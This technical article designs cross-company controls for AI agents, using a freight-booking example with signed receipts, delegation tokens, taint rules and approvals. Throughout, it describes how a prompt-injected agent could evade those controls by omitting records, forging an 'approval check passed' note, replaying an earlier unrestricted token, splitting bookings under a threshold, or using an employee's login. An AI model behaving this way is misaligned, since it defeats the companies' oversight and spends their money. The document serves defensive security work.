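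*Epistemic Guard* (2026) describes a proxy outside the agent's process that signs a receipt for every tool call. The receipt includes the arguments, a hash of the output, and whether the call ran and succeeded. The software has no function for signing text that the model wrote, so an agent couldn't use it to get a signed statement such as "approval check passed".

A separate signer isn't enough if it relies on the agent to report its own steps. Bates describes a helper program, or "sidecar", that builds and signs records from the agent's reports. This protects the key, but the agent can still invent or omit a step. The gateway therefore has to carry the calls itself. It should also fill in each record's parents, listing everything the agent has read because it can't tell which sources influenced the model's output. The broker would then get some unnecessary warnings, but the agent couldn't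 leave out M2.

Figuera (2026) proposes in *Notarized Agents* that the service an agent calls should sign a receipt. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a public log. The encryption key is in the agent's signed authorization token, so the agent can't substitute another. In the freight booking, the crate supplier could sign a receipt for €4,200, and the buying agent couldn't change the amount.

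Figuera acknowledges that services have no reason to issue receipts yet, and that a service may collude with the company running the agent. Signet is the only one of the seven agent-receipt projects in Figuera's survey that has the called server sign the receipt. Taint is a particular problem because the terminal's public website would have to sign a receipt for every visitor. The receipts also go to the manufacturer, which could again choose which ones to show the broker.

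Two parties can also sign the same record. In *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), an agent signs first, and an enforcement service then signs both the record and the agent's signature. If the carrier signed B1 this way, neither company could later claim a different price. But the signatures would prove only that the companies had agreed on what to write. They could sign for €4,900, just below the approval threshold, and settle the other €1,400 separately.

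**Hardware attestation.** A processor with a built-in key can hash the program it has loaded and sign the hash. The broker compares this hash with the hash of a gateway program it has already reviewed. If they match, the manufacturer hasn't replaced the gateway with one that signs false records. The CAAM draft at the IETF (2026) applies an existing attestation architecture to agents' execution environments. *Agent-OSI* (2026), which describes a marketplace where agents pay each other for work, uses ordinary signed logs in its prototype and leaves hardware attestation as a possible extension.

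Attesting the agent itself would be less useful. It would show which program and model ran, but the expected model can still copy a planted address into its notes. Even an attested gateway records only what passes through it.

### Hiding the contents

The manufacturer may not want the broker or carrier to read everything in its records. The SHA-256 hashes that Nennemann specifies have no added randomness, so they don't protect a whole-euro price from guessing. A laptop can try 10,000 possible prices in well under a second, and the same attack works on a longer message if the price is the only unknown part.

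*Salting* prevents this. The manufacturer adds a long random number, the *salt*, before hashing:

h = SHA-256(salt ‖ price)

Here ‖ means joining the two values. With a 128-bit salt, an attacker would have to try 2¹²⁸ salts for each price. The manufacturer can later reveal the salt and the price to an auditor, and in practice can't find another pair that gives the same hash. It needs a new salt each time, because two equal prices with the same salt would have the same hash. The hash in an ECT covers the raw data, so the manufacturer can include the salt in its message to the broker. The broker can then check the hash, but a carrier that receives only the record can't guess the price.

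Salting doesn't hide the rest of the record. An action called `read_price_list` reveals that there is a price list, and the times and parents reveal how the manufacturer works. ATP lets a company withhold a whole record and give only its number, as long as it declares the omission. The broker would learn that M3 had two parents, without learning what they were. But an ATP number is a hash of the record, so a broker who can guess every field can confirm the guess. A random field in each record would prevent that too.

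*Selective disclosure* hides individual facts within a signed record. Suppose the manufacturer's gateway records the crate supplier, the amount spent and whether the agent has read untrusted content. It hashes each fact with its own salt and signs the list of three hashes. The manufacturer sends the broker the signed list with the amount, the taint fact and their salts, but not the supplier's name. The broker hashes the two facts with their salts, finds both hashes in the list and checks the signature. The broker can then show the carrier the taint fact without the amount. SD-JWT, an existing format, does this for the claims in a JWT.

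The party that presents the record chooses what to reveal, so it can hide the taint fact. The broker should assume the unfavourable answer when a fact is hidden, or the gateway should put the facts that a rule depends on in the part of the record that others can't hide.

A *zero-knowledge proof* goes further by showing that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The manufacturer could prove that the hidden amounts in its signed records, plus €6,300, total at most €10,000. With the €4,200 for crates on record, the total would be €10,500, so no valid proof would exist and the broker would refuse the truck. The manufacturer could also prove that none of a given set of records has an untrusted mark.

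Such a proof covers only the records that go into it. If the manufacturer leaves out M1, the remaining amounts are within the limit and the proof is still valid. If the agent never recorded the web page, it can also validly prove that no record has an untrusted mark. The gateway could sign the number of records and a hash of the whole set, and the proof could then cover everything the gateway had recorded. But a gateway that knows the total can sign "€5,800 left" instead, which is much easier. A zero-knowledge proof is more useful when the amounts come from several companies that don't want to show each other their prices.

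## Putting history into delegated tokens

The carrier's software may never read a signed step record, but it already refuses any call without a valid access token. If the token contains a history claim, the software receives that claim in something it has to open anyway. Some tokens come entirely from an authorization server, so a company that wants to pass on its authority must ask the server for a new one. Other tokens let each holder add restrictions without asking anyone.

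### Tokens that an issuer writes

Because an MCP access token works at one server only, the carrier doesn't learn whose task it is serving. *Token exchange*, an OAuth standard from 2020, can fix this. A program sends an authorization server the token it received and gets back a new one for the next server. The new token keeps the original party as the subject, `sub`, and names the program in the *actor claim*, `act`. If the old token already had an actor, that actor goes inside the new one:

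```json
{
  "sub": "manufacturer.example/staff/logistics-manager",
  "act": {
    "sub": "broker.example/agents/freight",
    "act": {
      "sub": "manufacturer.example/agents/buying"
    }
  }
}
```

The carrier can see here that the broker's agent is calling, that the buying agent acted before it, and that both use the manager's authority. This delegation chain lists the latest actor first and contains no prices, web pages or approvals.

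In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out that the standard treats earlier actors as informational only and doesn't define how to preserve the path over several exchanges. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) supplies some of the missing rules. A server that adds an actor must nest the whole earlier chain inside it, and must refuse the request rather than shorten the chain if it would become too long for the server. An honest server therefore can't drop the buying agent, but the carrier still depends on the last server's honesty because the nested names carry no proof of their own.

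Each boundary between companies also adds calls to authorization servers. In a March version of the profile, McGuinness describes an agent booking a trip for an employee. The agent gets a grant from the employer's server, exchanges it for an access token at the travel company's server, and then calls the booking tool. At two authorization calls per boundary, the freight booking, which crosses two boundaries, would take four.

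*OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses the missing proof by having each server that adds an actor sign a receipt for that step, which includes a hash of the previous receipt. The carrier could then check the manufacturer's receipt with the manufacturer's public key, even though another company's server issued the token that contains it. This stops a dishonest intermediate server from inventing earlier steps, provided the carrier has decided in advance which issuers to trust. The receipts don't carry over if a server reissues the token under a different name for the subject without adding an actor. A valid receipt shows that a delegation took place, but not that it is still in force.

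*OAuth Actor-Signed Hop Proofs*, a companion draft by McGuinness (2026), notes that a server could still sign a receipt for an actor that never took part. It therefore has each actor sign for its own participation. The June version of the draft by Prasad and colleagues offers six profiles that differ in how much of the path they disclose. According to McGuinness, their design keeps the evidence for each step on the authorization server and puts only a short commitment to it in the token. The token stays smaller, but a receiver needs access to the server to see the evidence.

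*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) describes a token that a company's token service issues when a request enters the company's systems. Every internal program passes the token on unchanged. Besides names, the token holds details of the request in one field, such as an order for 100 shares, and circumstances in another, such as the caller's network address. Because the details are fixed, no program on the way can turn 100 shares into 1,000, but the token also can't record a history that changes while the agent works.

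The token service can issue a replacement token that adds facts or narrows the permitted actions, but never one that widens them. The service must preserve the list of programs that requested the earlier tokens. The July draft doesn't specify how, and its `req_wl` field holds only one program's name. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026), an individual extension, appends each new program's name to that field.

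Raut also adds the current agent, the first agent, a count of agents and, optionally, the lowest assurance level among them. The assurance level behaves like taint. If an outside agent rated "low" calls an internal agent rated "high", the transaction stays "low". The count is correct only if every agent gets a replacement token before it calls the next program. An agent that forwards the token it received leaves the old count in place, which Raut calls "stale chain metadata".

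A company could add its own taint mark next to these fields. But receivers must ignore fields they don't recognize, and Raut requires the token service to strip company-specific fields before a token leaves the trust domain, so the mark would be gone when the broker needs it. A Transaction Token also isn't valid in another domain. *Transaction Token Authorization Grant Profile for OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining* (2026) proposes exchanging it for a grant that can cross the boundary, and Liu and Ni (2026), in *Cross-domain Transaction Tokens*, propose a version that works across several domains.

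*Identity Propagation Context for Multi-Hop Delegation in OAuth 2.0 Environments* (Sharma, 2026) passes a signed list of parties, from the responsible person to the current agent, so that services don't have to ask a token service at each step. Each service checks the signature, replaces it with its own and forwards the list. The third service therefore can't check whether the first ever signed, and one compromised service can forge the whole list for every service after it. Sharma accepts this because a single operator runs all the services, and rules out use between organizations.

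| Format | What it records | Who must be reachable | Leaves one trust domain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor claim with Actor Profile | who acted, in order | authorization servers, at every exchange | yes, each domain issues a new token |
| Actor receipts | which server added each actor | the same servers, and their public keys | yes |
| Transaction Token | details of the request, and who asked for the token | the domain's token service, at the start and for each replacement | no |
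| Transaction Token for agents | also the number of agents and the lowest assurance level | the token service, at every agent | no |
| Identity Propagation Context | the parties from the person to the current agent | the service that creates it, and the previous signer's public key | no |

None of these formats has a standard field for taint or for money spent so far. An issuer could add one, but the issuer isn't involved when the buying agent opens a web page, so it needs that information from another source. Raut forbids the token service from relying on an agent's own report for any company-specific field that affects authorization, so the information has to come from a mediator, such as the manufacturer's gateway.

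### Tokens that each holder narrows

*Macaroons*, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, let a holder restrict a token without contacting the issuer. The issuer has a secret key K and computes a chain of MACs, using each result as the key for the next:

k₀ = MAC(K, token number)
k₁ = MAC(k₀, "book trucks only")
k₂ = MAC(k₁, "no outside messages")

The token contains only its number, the restrictions and the last result. Anyone who holds k₁ can compute k₂, but nobody can compute k₁ from k₂, so a broker that receives k₂ can't remove the restriction "no outside messages". To check the token, the issuer recomputes the chain from K and tests every restriction against the request.

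According to *AIP* (Prakash, 2026), the drawback is that every party that checks a macaroon needs the secret key and could use it to forge one. If the manufacturer gave the carrier the key K, the carrier could write itself a booking in the manufacturer's name. Prakash also considers macaroon restrictions too simple for conditional policies.

*Biscuit* is a token format that replaces the MACs with public-key signatures. Each token is a chain of blocks that anyone with the issuer's public key can verify. A block can contain checks written in Datalog, the logic language that FORGE uses, and a request must pass the checks in every block. Biscuit doesn't define how to find an agent's key or where to put the token in an MCP or A2A message.

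Google DeepMind's *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes *Delegation Capability Tokens*, which apply macaroons to agents that pass tasks to each other. Prakash calls the work a position paper with no protocol or implementation.

### The three blocks of the Agent Identity Protocol

Prakash's own Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), from March 2026, builds on Biscuit and adds the missing parts. A client sends the token in a header with each MCP call, or in the task metadata of an A2A message. The token grows as blocks of three types are added.

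The *authority block* comes from the person or system that starts the task. It sets the permitted tools, a budget, an expiry time and the maximum number of delegations. A *delegation block* names the agents that give and receive the authority. It also narrows the permissions and must include a purpose. In Prakash's example, a root system allows all tools and a budget of $5.00. An orchestrating agent delegates searching and browsing with a budget of $0.50, and a research agent delegates only searching, with a budget of $0.10, to a temporary helper.

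When the helper finishes, it may append a *completion block* with a hash of its result and the cost, here $0.03. Only this block records something an agent did with a tool. The helper signs it, so it is a self-report unless the delegating agent or an outside party checks the result and adds a signature. Because the block is optional, an agent can also leave it out to avoid reporting a purchase.

AIP also has a compact format for a single call without a delegation chain. It is an ordinary signed JWT of 356 bytes, which Prakash's Rust program checked in 0.049 milliseconds. In the chained format, each delegation block adds 340 to 380 bytes. A token with five delegations reached 2,448 bytes in Rust and took 0.745 milliseconds to check.

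Prakash also measured AIP with two agents that used the model Gemini 2.5 Flash. Over ten runs, creating, extending and checking the token added 2.35 milliseconds to an average total of 2,749, or 0.086%. The tests ran on a single machine, so they leave out network delays between companies, but the signatures are fast enough.

Prakash tested security with 600 attack attempts, 100 in each of six categories. AIP rejected all of them, and a plain signed JWT rejected those in four categories.

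| Attack | Plain JWT | Bearing on history |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a tool that the token doesn't permit | rejected | none, it concerns authority |
| Delegating more often than the limit allows | accepted | counts the hand-overs in one chain |
| Using an expired token | rejected | stops an old token, but only after it expires |
| Checking against the wrong key | rejected | shows that an unrelated key can't vouch for the token |
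| Leaving the purpose empty | accepted | forces an agent to write something, true or not |
| Altering a character of the token | rejected | protects claims that are already in it |

The two attacks that only AIP stopped come closest to testing history, but neither involves a false or missing event. An agent could write "book freight" as the purpose and omit the web page, and the token would pass. The hundred attempts in each category repeat one test of one rule, so the 600 rejections are better evidence that the code is correct than that it protects against inventive attackers. No category covers a holder that presents an earlier token while it is still valid.

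### Why a later restriction doesn't bind the holder

Let A(t) be the set of requests that token t permits. Suppose someone appends a block b that allows only the requests in a set B. The new token permits

A(t + b) = A(t) ∩ B

This can never be larger than A(t), whatever b contains. That suits a taint rule, because the block "now tainted, no outside messages" only removes permissions, and a broker that receives only t + b can't recover them.

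The buying agent is in a different position because it had t first. If it kept a copy, it can choose which token to present, and the requests open to it are

A(t) ∪ A(t + b) = A(t)

Adding a block to a token does not restrict the original token, which the agent still holds. Suppose the agent receives a token at 10:00 that permits outside messages, and reads the terminal's web page at 10:05. Well-behaved software then appends the restriction, but an agent that follows the planted instruction can send its message with the 10:00 token instead.

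It can also delegate from the 10:00 token. The broker then receives a valid chain without the restriction, which is another case of omission. The signatures in the chain stop the broker from removing a block, but they can't show that a holder used a copy from before the block was added.

Binding the token to a key doesn't help either. The caller then has to prove that it holds a certain private key, which stops a thief who has copied the token but not the buying agent, which has the key. Prakash acknowledges that AIP doesn't prevent a captured token from being replayed within its lifetime, and names transport security and one-time values as the main defense. Those don't stop a rightful holder from choosing to use its older token.

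Tokens written by an issuer have the same weakness. Tulshibagwale and colleagues' rules for replacement tokens don't require anyone to cancel the old token. In Abadi and Fournet's scheme, by contrast, the system itself overwrote a program's rights, and the program had no earlier copy to use instead.

An approval, by contrast, lets an agent do more, so an agent gains nothing by presenting the earlier token, which permits less. But a holder can't append an approval, because an appended block can only restrict what the token permits. Either the manufacturer has to issue a new token, or the first block has to contain a condition that a separately signed approval can satisfy.

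### Making an earlier token useless

A receiver could accept each token only once, by storing its number until the token expires and refusing repeats. Tulshibagwale and colleagues call this very strong protection against replay when strictly enforced, but note that it may not be feasible when copies of a server share no data. Since MCP now lets any copy of a server answer a request, the copies of the carrier's server would need to share a list of used numbers. Retries also become harder. If the reply to a booking gets lost and the broker's software sends the same token again, the carrier refuses it. Sharma's Identity Propagation Context has the same problem, and requires a fresh context for each retry.

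Single use doesn't solve the freight case, because the buying agent may never have used its 10:00 token, so no receiver has the number on its list of used tokens. If holders can extend tokens, the agent can also reuse a spent one by appending a harmless restriction, such as "valid this week only", which changes the final signature. A receiver that tracks final signatures would accept the token as new. A receiver that tracks the authority block would detect the reuse, but the first use would then cancel every branch of the task.

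A short lifetime limits how long the agent can use the earlier token. Tulshibagwale and colleagues expect minutes or less, Sharma recommends at most five minutes, and Prakash prefers less than an hour. An agent can send an email seconds after reading a page, so even a five-minute token leaves it enough time. A one-hour task also needs twelve five-minute tokens, and the work stops if the issuer is down for longer than five minutes. The issuer must learn that the agent read the page before the next renewal, or it will issue another token that permits outside messages.

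Issuing a new token after each read works only if the agent can't keep using the old one. The manufacturer's gateway should therefore hold the token and attach it to the agent's outgoing calls, so that the agent never has a copy. When the agent requests the web page, the gateway fetches the page, narrows the token, deletes the earlier version, and only then delivers the page.

A gateway that appends the restriction itself needs no extra network call, and adding a delegation took about half a millisecond in Prakash's test. With an issuer-written token, the gateway has to call the issuer, but only when the history changes in a way that matters to a rule. For example, the first untrusted page taints the task and requires a call, but nineteen more pages don't change the taint and require none. When the gateway is down, the agent can't call anyone. A receiver that requires a token refuses messages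 that bypass the gateway, but nothing stops the agent from bypassing it to read a public website, and that read adds no taint to the token.

The issuer can also keep a register of each task's current state. The 10:00 token would have version number 1, and the number in the register would rise to 2 because of the web page. Before acting, the carrier asks the manufacturer for the current number and refuses the version 1 token. OAuth already supports such queries through *token introspection*. McGuinness explains that introspection returns the issuer's current view of a token, while receipts remain useful when the issuer can't be reached.

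The register works even if the agent has kept every token it ever received. The gateway must update the register before delivering the page, since otherwise the agent could read the page and send a message before the update. The carrier needs an answer from the manufacturer for every call, and if none comes, it must either refuse the booking or go ahead unchecked. If the carrier caches each answer for a minute, it sends fewer queries, but an earlier token may keep working for up to a minute longer.

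The table below compares the overhead for a one-hour task that reads twenty untrusted pages and makes five calls to other companies. It includes only what the taint rule needs.

| Measure | Extra calls | During an outage | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-use tokens | 5 tokens from the issuer, 5 checks of a shared list | no new tokens, or no checks | an earlier token that nobody has used |
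| Five-minute tokens | 12 tokens from the issuer | the task stops within five minutes | an earlier token, for up to five minutes |
| Gateway keeps the token | none if it appends, 1 if an issuer writes the token | the agent's calls stop | the effect of pages read outside the gateway |
| Register of current state | 1 update, 5 questions | receivers refuse calls or skip the check | the effect of pages that nobody reported |

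The gateway is the cheapest of these and closes the gap most fully inside the manufacturer. It can't take a token back from the broker, though. If the manufacturer learns after the hand-over that a source was untrustworthy, only a short life or a register will help. (The next section covers revocation between organizations.)

### The freight rules in one chain

Suppose the manufacturer's gateway holds the token and has recorded the web page, the price list and the €4,200 for crates. That leaves €5,800. The gateway sets aside €500 for a customs firm's agent and gives the broker €5,300. The two branches share the same authority block. The broker's branch could look like this, in words instead of Datalog:

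```
Block 0: authority
  signer:  manufacturer
  may:     order crates, book trucks, send messages, file customs papers
  budget:  €10,000
  check:   each price is at most €5,000,
           or an approval with the manager's signature covers it
  expires: in one hour

Block 1: delegation to the broker's agent
  signer:  manufacturer's gateway
  purpose: ship 20 pallets, Turin to Rotterdam
  may:     book trucks, send messages
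  budget:  €5,300
  check:   every recipient belongs to one of the three companies
  check:   no data labelled manufacturer:rates goes to the carrier

Block 2: delegation for calls to the carrier
  signer:  broker's gateway
  purpose: book a truck and confirm delivery
  check:   valid only at this carrier's server
```

The broker's gateway adds the last block because the carrier becomes a holder of the token on receipt. Without the check in that block, the carrier could present the token to another carrier.

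The truck at €6,300 now fails because it exceeds the branch's €5,300 budget. A manager's approval wouldn't change that, since the budget is a separate check, and the whole task would cost €10,500. A truck at €5,200 would fit the budget but need the approval. The check in block 0 requires the manager's signature, so the words "approval check passed" don't satisfy it. The broker's agent would have to pause the task and ask for the signature.

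The carrier's message tool would reject the planted email address, which belongs to none of the three companies. It can enforce the restriction without any information about why the restriction exists or which page the buying agent read.

The price-list check is different because the carrier can't enforce it. By the time the carrier evaluates the token, it has already received the rival's €4,800 figure. The broker's gateway has to run this check before it sends anything, using the label on the figure. A token can still carry the rule to the broker.

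The token can only partly enforce the spending limit. Prakash defines an AIP budget as a ceiling for one token, not a running balance, and leaves the surrounding software to track the total. AIP's verifier checks only that the stated budget isn't negative, so the carrier would need extra code to compare it with the price. Even then, the broker could book a truck for €4,900 at each of two carriers, spending €9,800 in total while keeping each booking under the €5,300 ceiling. A completion block for the first booking wouldn't prevent the second, because the broker can present the earlier version of the token, without that block. The broker's gateway therefore needs a counter for total spending in its branch.

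The manufacturer's gateway needs one too, because the chain ensures that no branch exceeds its parent but doesn't check the branches' total. The gateway could have given each of the two branches €5,800, and both tokens would have been valid narrowings of the €10,000 in block 0, even though together they allow €11,600.

The chain can make a receiver reject a token with restrictions it doesn't support, which is an advantage over adding a field to a Transaction Token, since receivers ignore fields they don't recognize. AIP's simple profile covers only tools, budget, depth and time, so some of the checks above need one of its richer profiles. A verifier that doesn't support the most expressive profile must reject any token that uses it, so a carrier with older software would refuse the booking instead of overlooking the restriction.

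The drawback is that the carrier needs every block to check the chain, so it can read that the broker may spend up to €5,300 and that prices above €5,000 need a manager's approval. Both figures are useful to a carrier about to quote a price. An issuer-written token could leave them out, because the issuer decides what to include each time. The broker could also keep the chain to itself, let its own gateway enforce it and call the carrier with an ordinary token. The carrier would then learn nothing about the budget, but the manufacturer would depend on the broker alone to enforce the rules.

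## Deciding what to send and what to accept

The manufacturer's gateway has to decide what to send before the notes and the €4,800 rate leave the company, because it can't get them back. Booking a truck or sending a message can be just as hard to undo, so the broker's gateway has to decide which claims to rely on before it does either.

### What the manufacturer should send

The gateway can put each piece of data through four steps:

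1. If the broker can do the job without the data, withhold it.
2. If something less sensitive would do, redact the data and send the substitute.
3. If the broker needs the data and its system can honour the label, send both on stated conditions.
4. Otherwise, refuse the hand-over, unless the data's owner agrees to declassify it.

Most of the freight notes never reach step 3. The broker needs only a limit, which the €5,300 budget and the €5,000 approval threshold already provide, so it doesn't need the rival's rate. It needs only two times from the web page, so the gateway can send "06:00" and "22:00" and drop the line with the planted address. Step 3 would matter if the manufacturer wanted the broker to choose among carriers by their agreed rates, because the broker would then need the price list itself.

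Even if the gateway sends none of the web page's text, it still has to tell the broker that the task is tainted, or forbid outside messages. The model that read the page also wrote the rest of the message, and the taint rule covers the whole task.

The manufacturer cannot easily tell whether the broker can honour a label. An agent card that lists the label format is only the broker's own statement. Hardware attestation of the broker's gateway would be better evidence, and a contract would at least let the manufacturer claim damages if the broker failed to honour the label.

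### Putting a promise on record

If the manufacturer attaches conditions to the data it sends, it needs a record that the broker accepted them. *Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) describes a format for such records that works as an extension to A2A or MCP. The agent that offers a service publishes its terms as numbered clauses. The calling agent must state whether it understood each clause and whether it disputes it, then accept, reject or conditionally accept the terms as a whole. After a conditional acceptance, the service blocks the functions that depend on disputed clauses and leaves the rest available. The caller must answer again if the terms change or if its own model, tools or instructions change. Before each action, the caller also records which clause it checked and why it went ahead.

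In Kadaboina's demonstration, a marketing agent accepted a ban on behavioural profiling and then asked a data service for two analyses. The software around the agents blocked the profiling request and allowed the request for general statistics.

In this design, the caller accepts the service's terms. In the freight booking, the service would have to accept the caller's terms instead, because the manufacturer is the caller and the data to protect belongs to it. The two companies would have to adapt the format so that the broker's agent answers the manufacturer's clauses before it receives the price list.

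Even then, the record would not enforce anything. The broker's agent could accept "do not show these rates to a carrier" and quote them to one anyway. Kadaboina assumes good faith and concedes that a dishonest agent would create false evidence, but argues that breaking an acknowledged ban is easier to prove in a dispute than breaking terms nobody read. The service in the original design can at least block its own functions, but the manufacturer has no such control once it has sent the price list. A recorded promise therefore justifies sending data only when the manufacturer could tolerate a leak.

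### Four checks on a history claim

The broker's gateway should check four things before it relies on a claim about the past:

1. **The issuer's key.** The signature must fit a key that the broker has already tied to the manufacturer, and to the person named in the claim. Thallapelly (2026), in *OASNT-CAID*, reports that an approval system once missed the second part. It accepted approvals signed with one person's key that named somebody else.
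2. **Freshness.** "€4,200 spent" becomes false as soon as the manufacturer buys something else. In a two-company demonstration by Fernandez, the receiver rejects a signed policy record that is more than 300 seconds old.
3. **Coverage.** The claim must state the fact that the rule needs, for this task. "Approval check passed" names no price and no person. Okutomi (2026), in *A Verifier-Side Acceptance Profile for Channel-Bound Agent Identity and Authorization*, uses the term "context diversion" for a related error, in which a receiver accepts valid material that belongs to a different task, customer or service.
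4. **The issuer's position.** A manager can vouch for an approval, and the manufacturer's gateway can vouch for the pages it fetched. Neither can vouch for what the broker's agent read after the hand-over.

The broker then allows the request, refuses it or asks a person. That person must have authority over the rule, so for the approval rule it is the manufacturer's manager, not an employee of the broker. The blog post *authorization denied is no longer enough* describes a control system that can also modify a request, for example by removing the rival's rate from a booking, or defer it until more information arrives.

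*Security Principal and Verifier Binding for Agent Communication Protocols* (Bu, 2026) separates the result of a check from the decision that follows. The broker may decline to book even when a signature is valid, and an inconclusive check doesn't by itself require it to refuse. The broker needs a written policy that maps each result to a decision.

### When a check gives no answer

A broker that treats every unproven claim as "invalid" will often try the wrong remedy. Bu's terms separate the cases:

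| What the broker finds | Result | What would settle it | Until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| No statement about untrusted content | indeterminate | a signed statement from the manufacturer's gateway | treat the task as tainted |
| A label its software doesn't know | unsupported | new software or an agreed translation | forward the data to nobody |
| A signed approval, but revocation data three hours old | indeterminate | a newer revocation list | hold the booking |
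| An approval for a different truck | unsatisfied | a new approval | refuse |

Asking the manager to approve again doesn't update an old revocation list, and resending an unknown label doesn't make it readable. When history is missing, the broker should treat the task as unapproved and tainted, and limit its spending to a fixed share of the budget.

When a decision needs several checks, one failure makes the whole result a failure. If none has failed but one is unsettled, the whole result is unsettled, so a valid signature on the approval can't make up for old revocation data.

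### Requirements for companies that have never met

The broker and the manufacturer can settle most of this in a contract. The carrier can't, because the broker may have found it an hour ago. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, an individual IETF draft from August, sets out ten requirements for such cases without choosing a format. Five of them matter most here:

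| Requirement | What it means for the carrier |
|---|---|
| Verification without prior agreement | it can check the manufacturer's authority although the two have no contract |
| No call back to the origin | it can decide from the request and stored data, without contacting the manufacturer |
| Bounded staleness | it refuses when its revocation data is older than a set limit |
| Composable audit | its records, the broker's and the manufacturer's fit together into one account |
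| Human approval | it can check that a person approved exactly this booking, and accepts the approval only once |

The other five concern narrowing authority at each step, proving possession of a key, keeping the original person's identity unchanged along the chain, checking that person's rights as well as the agent's, and working over existing protocols. *A Layered Requirements Mapping for Cross-Organization Agent Delegation* (2026) compares two proposals with the nine requirements of an earlier version, which didn't include human approval.

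Reece divides first contact into two problems. The carrier must obtain the manufacturer's public key and know that the key belongs to the real manufacturer. Technology can solve the first, for example with a standard web address where each company publishes its keys. At its July 2026 meeting, the IETF group on workload identity listed a draft on this among proposed work it had not adopted. No technology fully solves the second, because someone has to connect the key to the real company at least once. The carrier could accept a key from the manufacturer's website for a small booking and phone the company before a large one.

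That effort isn't repeated for each booking, because once the carrier has accepted a key, the manufacturer can sign each new key with the old one and the carrier can follow the chain. Fernandez's design is stricter: if the two companies register their keys with different authorities, both authorities must first sign an agreement to recognize each other, and that recognition doesn't extend to third parties. This makes first contact safer, but a broker couldn't bring in a new carrier at short notice.

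### How old revocation data may be

Reece gives three reasons for not calling the manufacturer during every booking. The call takes time, the booking fails if the manufacturer's server is down, and the manufacturer learns where and when others use its authority. The broker may not want its client to see every carrier it approaches. But a carrier that doesn't call may not learn that the manufacturer has withdrawn an approval.

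Suppose the manufacturer signs a new revocation list every 15 minutes. The carrier fetches the latest list every 5 minutes and doesn't rely on one that is more than 60 minutes old. The manufacturer signs a list at 10:00 and withdraws an approval at 10:01. The 10:15 list is the first to include the withdrawal, and the carrier has it by 10:20. Until then, a booking with the withdrawn approval succeeds. If the carrier loses its connection at 10:05, it keeps using the 10:00 list until 11:00, so the withdrawn approval works for 59 minutes. From 11:00, the carrier refuses every booking that needs the list, including those with valid approvals.

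In general, let P be the time between lists, F the time between fetches and B the age limit. A withdrawn approval can work for up to P + F in normal operation and up to B during an outage. The carrier can keep booking through any outage shorter than B − (P + F). With P + F = 20 minutes, the choice looks like this:

| Age limit | Longest use of a withdrawn approval | Outage that never stops bookings |
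|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 20 minutes | none |
| 60 minutes | 60 minutes | up to 40 minutes |
| 4 hours | 4 hours | up to 3 hours 40 minutes |

An age limit below 20 minutes would stop some bookings even when everything works.

Making approvals expire quickly also limits the damage. In an example from *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), an approval is valid for 15 minutes. If the manager had signed at 9:55, the approval would have expired at 10:10, nine minutes after its withdrawal. This doesn't help against a stolen key, because the thief can sign new approvals. Fernandez points out that a stolen key works until the receiver learns of the revocation, and that the protocol can't undo actions completed before then. If the manufacturer took two hours to notice the theft, the key could work for up to three hours under the 60-minute limit.

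Reece sets no figures but wants the age limit to depend on what is at stake. The carrier might accept a four-hour-old list for a €300 delivery but require one less than 20 minutes old for a booking above €5,000. The carrier may also call the manufacturer about an expensive booking, since it only has to be able to decide without calling.

### One approval for one booking

A truck at €5,200 fits the broker's budget but needs a manager's approval. Under Reece's requirement, the approval must cover the exact action, including its details, its target and the person or company on whose behalf the agent acts. If the price rises by even €10, the broker must ask the manager again. An approval for any truck up to €6,500 would save the manager some work, but it would be what Bu calls a "standing grant", which covers a class of future actions.

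The carrier must use its own booking data, not the broker's description, to determine what it is about to do, and must compare the result with the approval. In Thallapelly's test case, someone submits a payment of 9,000.00 to one account with an approval for a payment of 100.00 to another. The receiver hashes the payment it is about to make, finds that the hash differs from the one in the approval, and refuses.

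As with single-use tokens, the carrier's servers must all share a record of used approvals to ensure that each approval is used only once. The carrier keeps this record, so its servers can check it without calling the manufacturer. But the approval must also name the carrier, since otherwise two carriers could each accept it once.

A refusal must not use up the approval. Suppose a compromised agent at the broker presents the €5,200 approval with a booking for €5,210. If the carrier marks the approval as used before it compares the prices, it refuses the booking and wastes a valid approval. The agent could repeat this until the manager gives up. An earlier version of Thallapelly's draft allowed this error. The carrier should reserve the approval and then make every comparison. If they all pass, it should mark the approval as used and book. Otherwise, it should release the approval.

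If the carrier's reply gets lost after the booking, the broker has to find out what happened to the first attempt. Reece forbids treating the old approval as permission to try again without checking. A valid approval can show which text the manager signed, but not that the text appeared on the screen or that the manager read or understood it.

### A requirement that doesn't travel, and a login outside the chain

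The demand for an approval must also reach the carrier. Reece requires the demand to travel inside the delegated authority, where later holders can tighten it but not remove it, and a receiver that doesn't recognize it must refuse the action. Two developers reported how well their systems meet the human-approval requirement, and neither system carried the demand in the chain. Schrock's EMILIA only partly meets the requirement because its current token format has no place for the demand. Thallapelly's OASNT keeps the demand in the receiver's own settings.

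Reece infers that existing token formats are the obstacle, but two self-reports are weak evidence for that. Reece also maintains a system that is said to exercise all ten requirements, but hasn't published details yet. The check in block 0 of the freight chain shows that a format with conditional rules can express the demand. Without such a check, the carrier would need its own setting for this manufacturer's €5,000 threshold, or it wouldn't know that an approval was due if the broker's agent left it out.

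Reece also warns about *ambient authority*, meaning credentials that the agent can use outside the chain. Suppose the broker's agent runs on a computer where an employee is still logged in to the carrier's website. The chain forbids booking the €6,300 truck, but the agent can book it through the website with the employee's account. The chain's checks would all work correctly, but none would apply to that booking. If the agent could use the manager's login, even a signed approval wouldn't show that a person was involved.

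The broker can prevent this by running the agent where it has no other credentials. The carrier can refuse ordinary logins for requests from agents, if it can tell agents from people. A carrier that can do neither should conclude only that the chain was valid, not that it controlled what the agent did.

### What refusing costs

A broker that refuses everything unproven will lose honest clients, because most of them can't yet prove much. In the AgentDojo tests described earlier, the strictest policy cut completed tasks by more than half.

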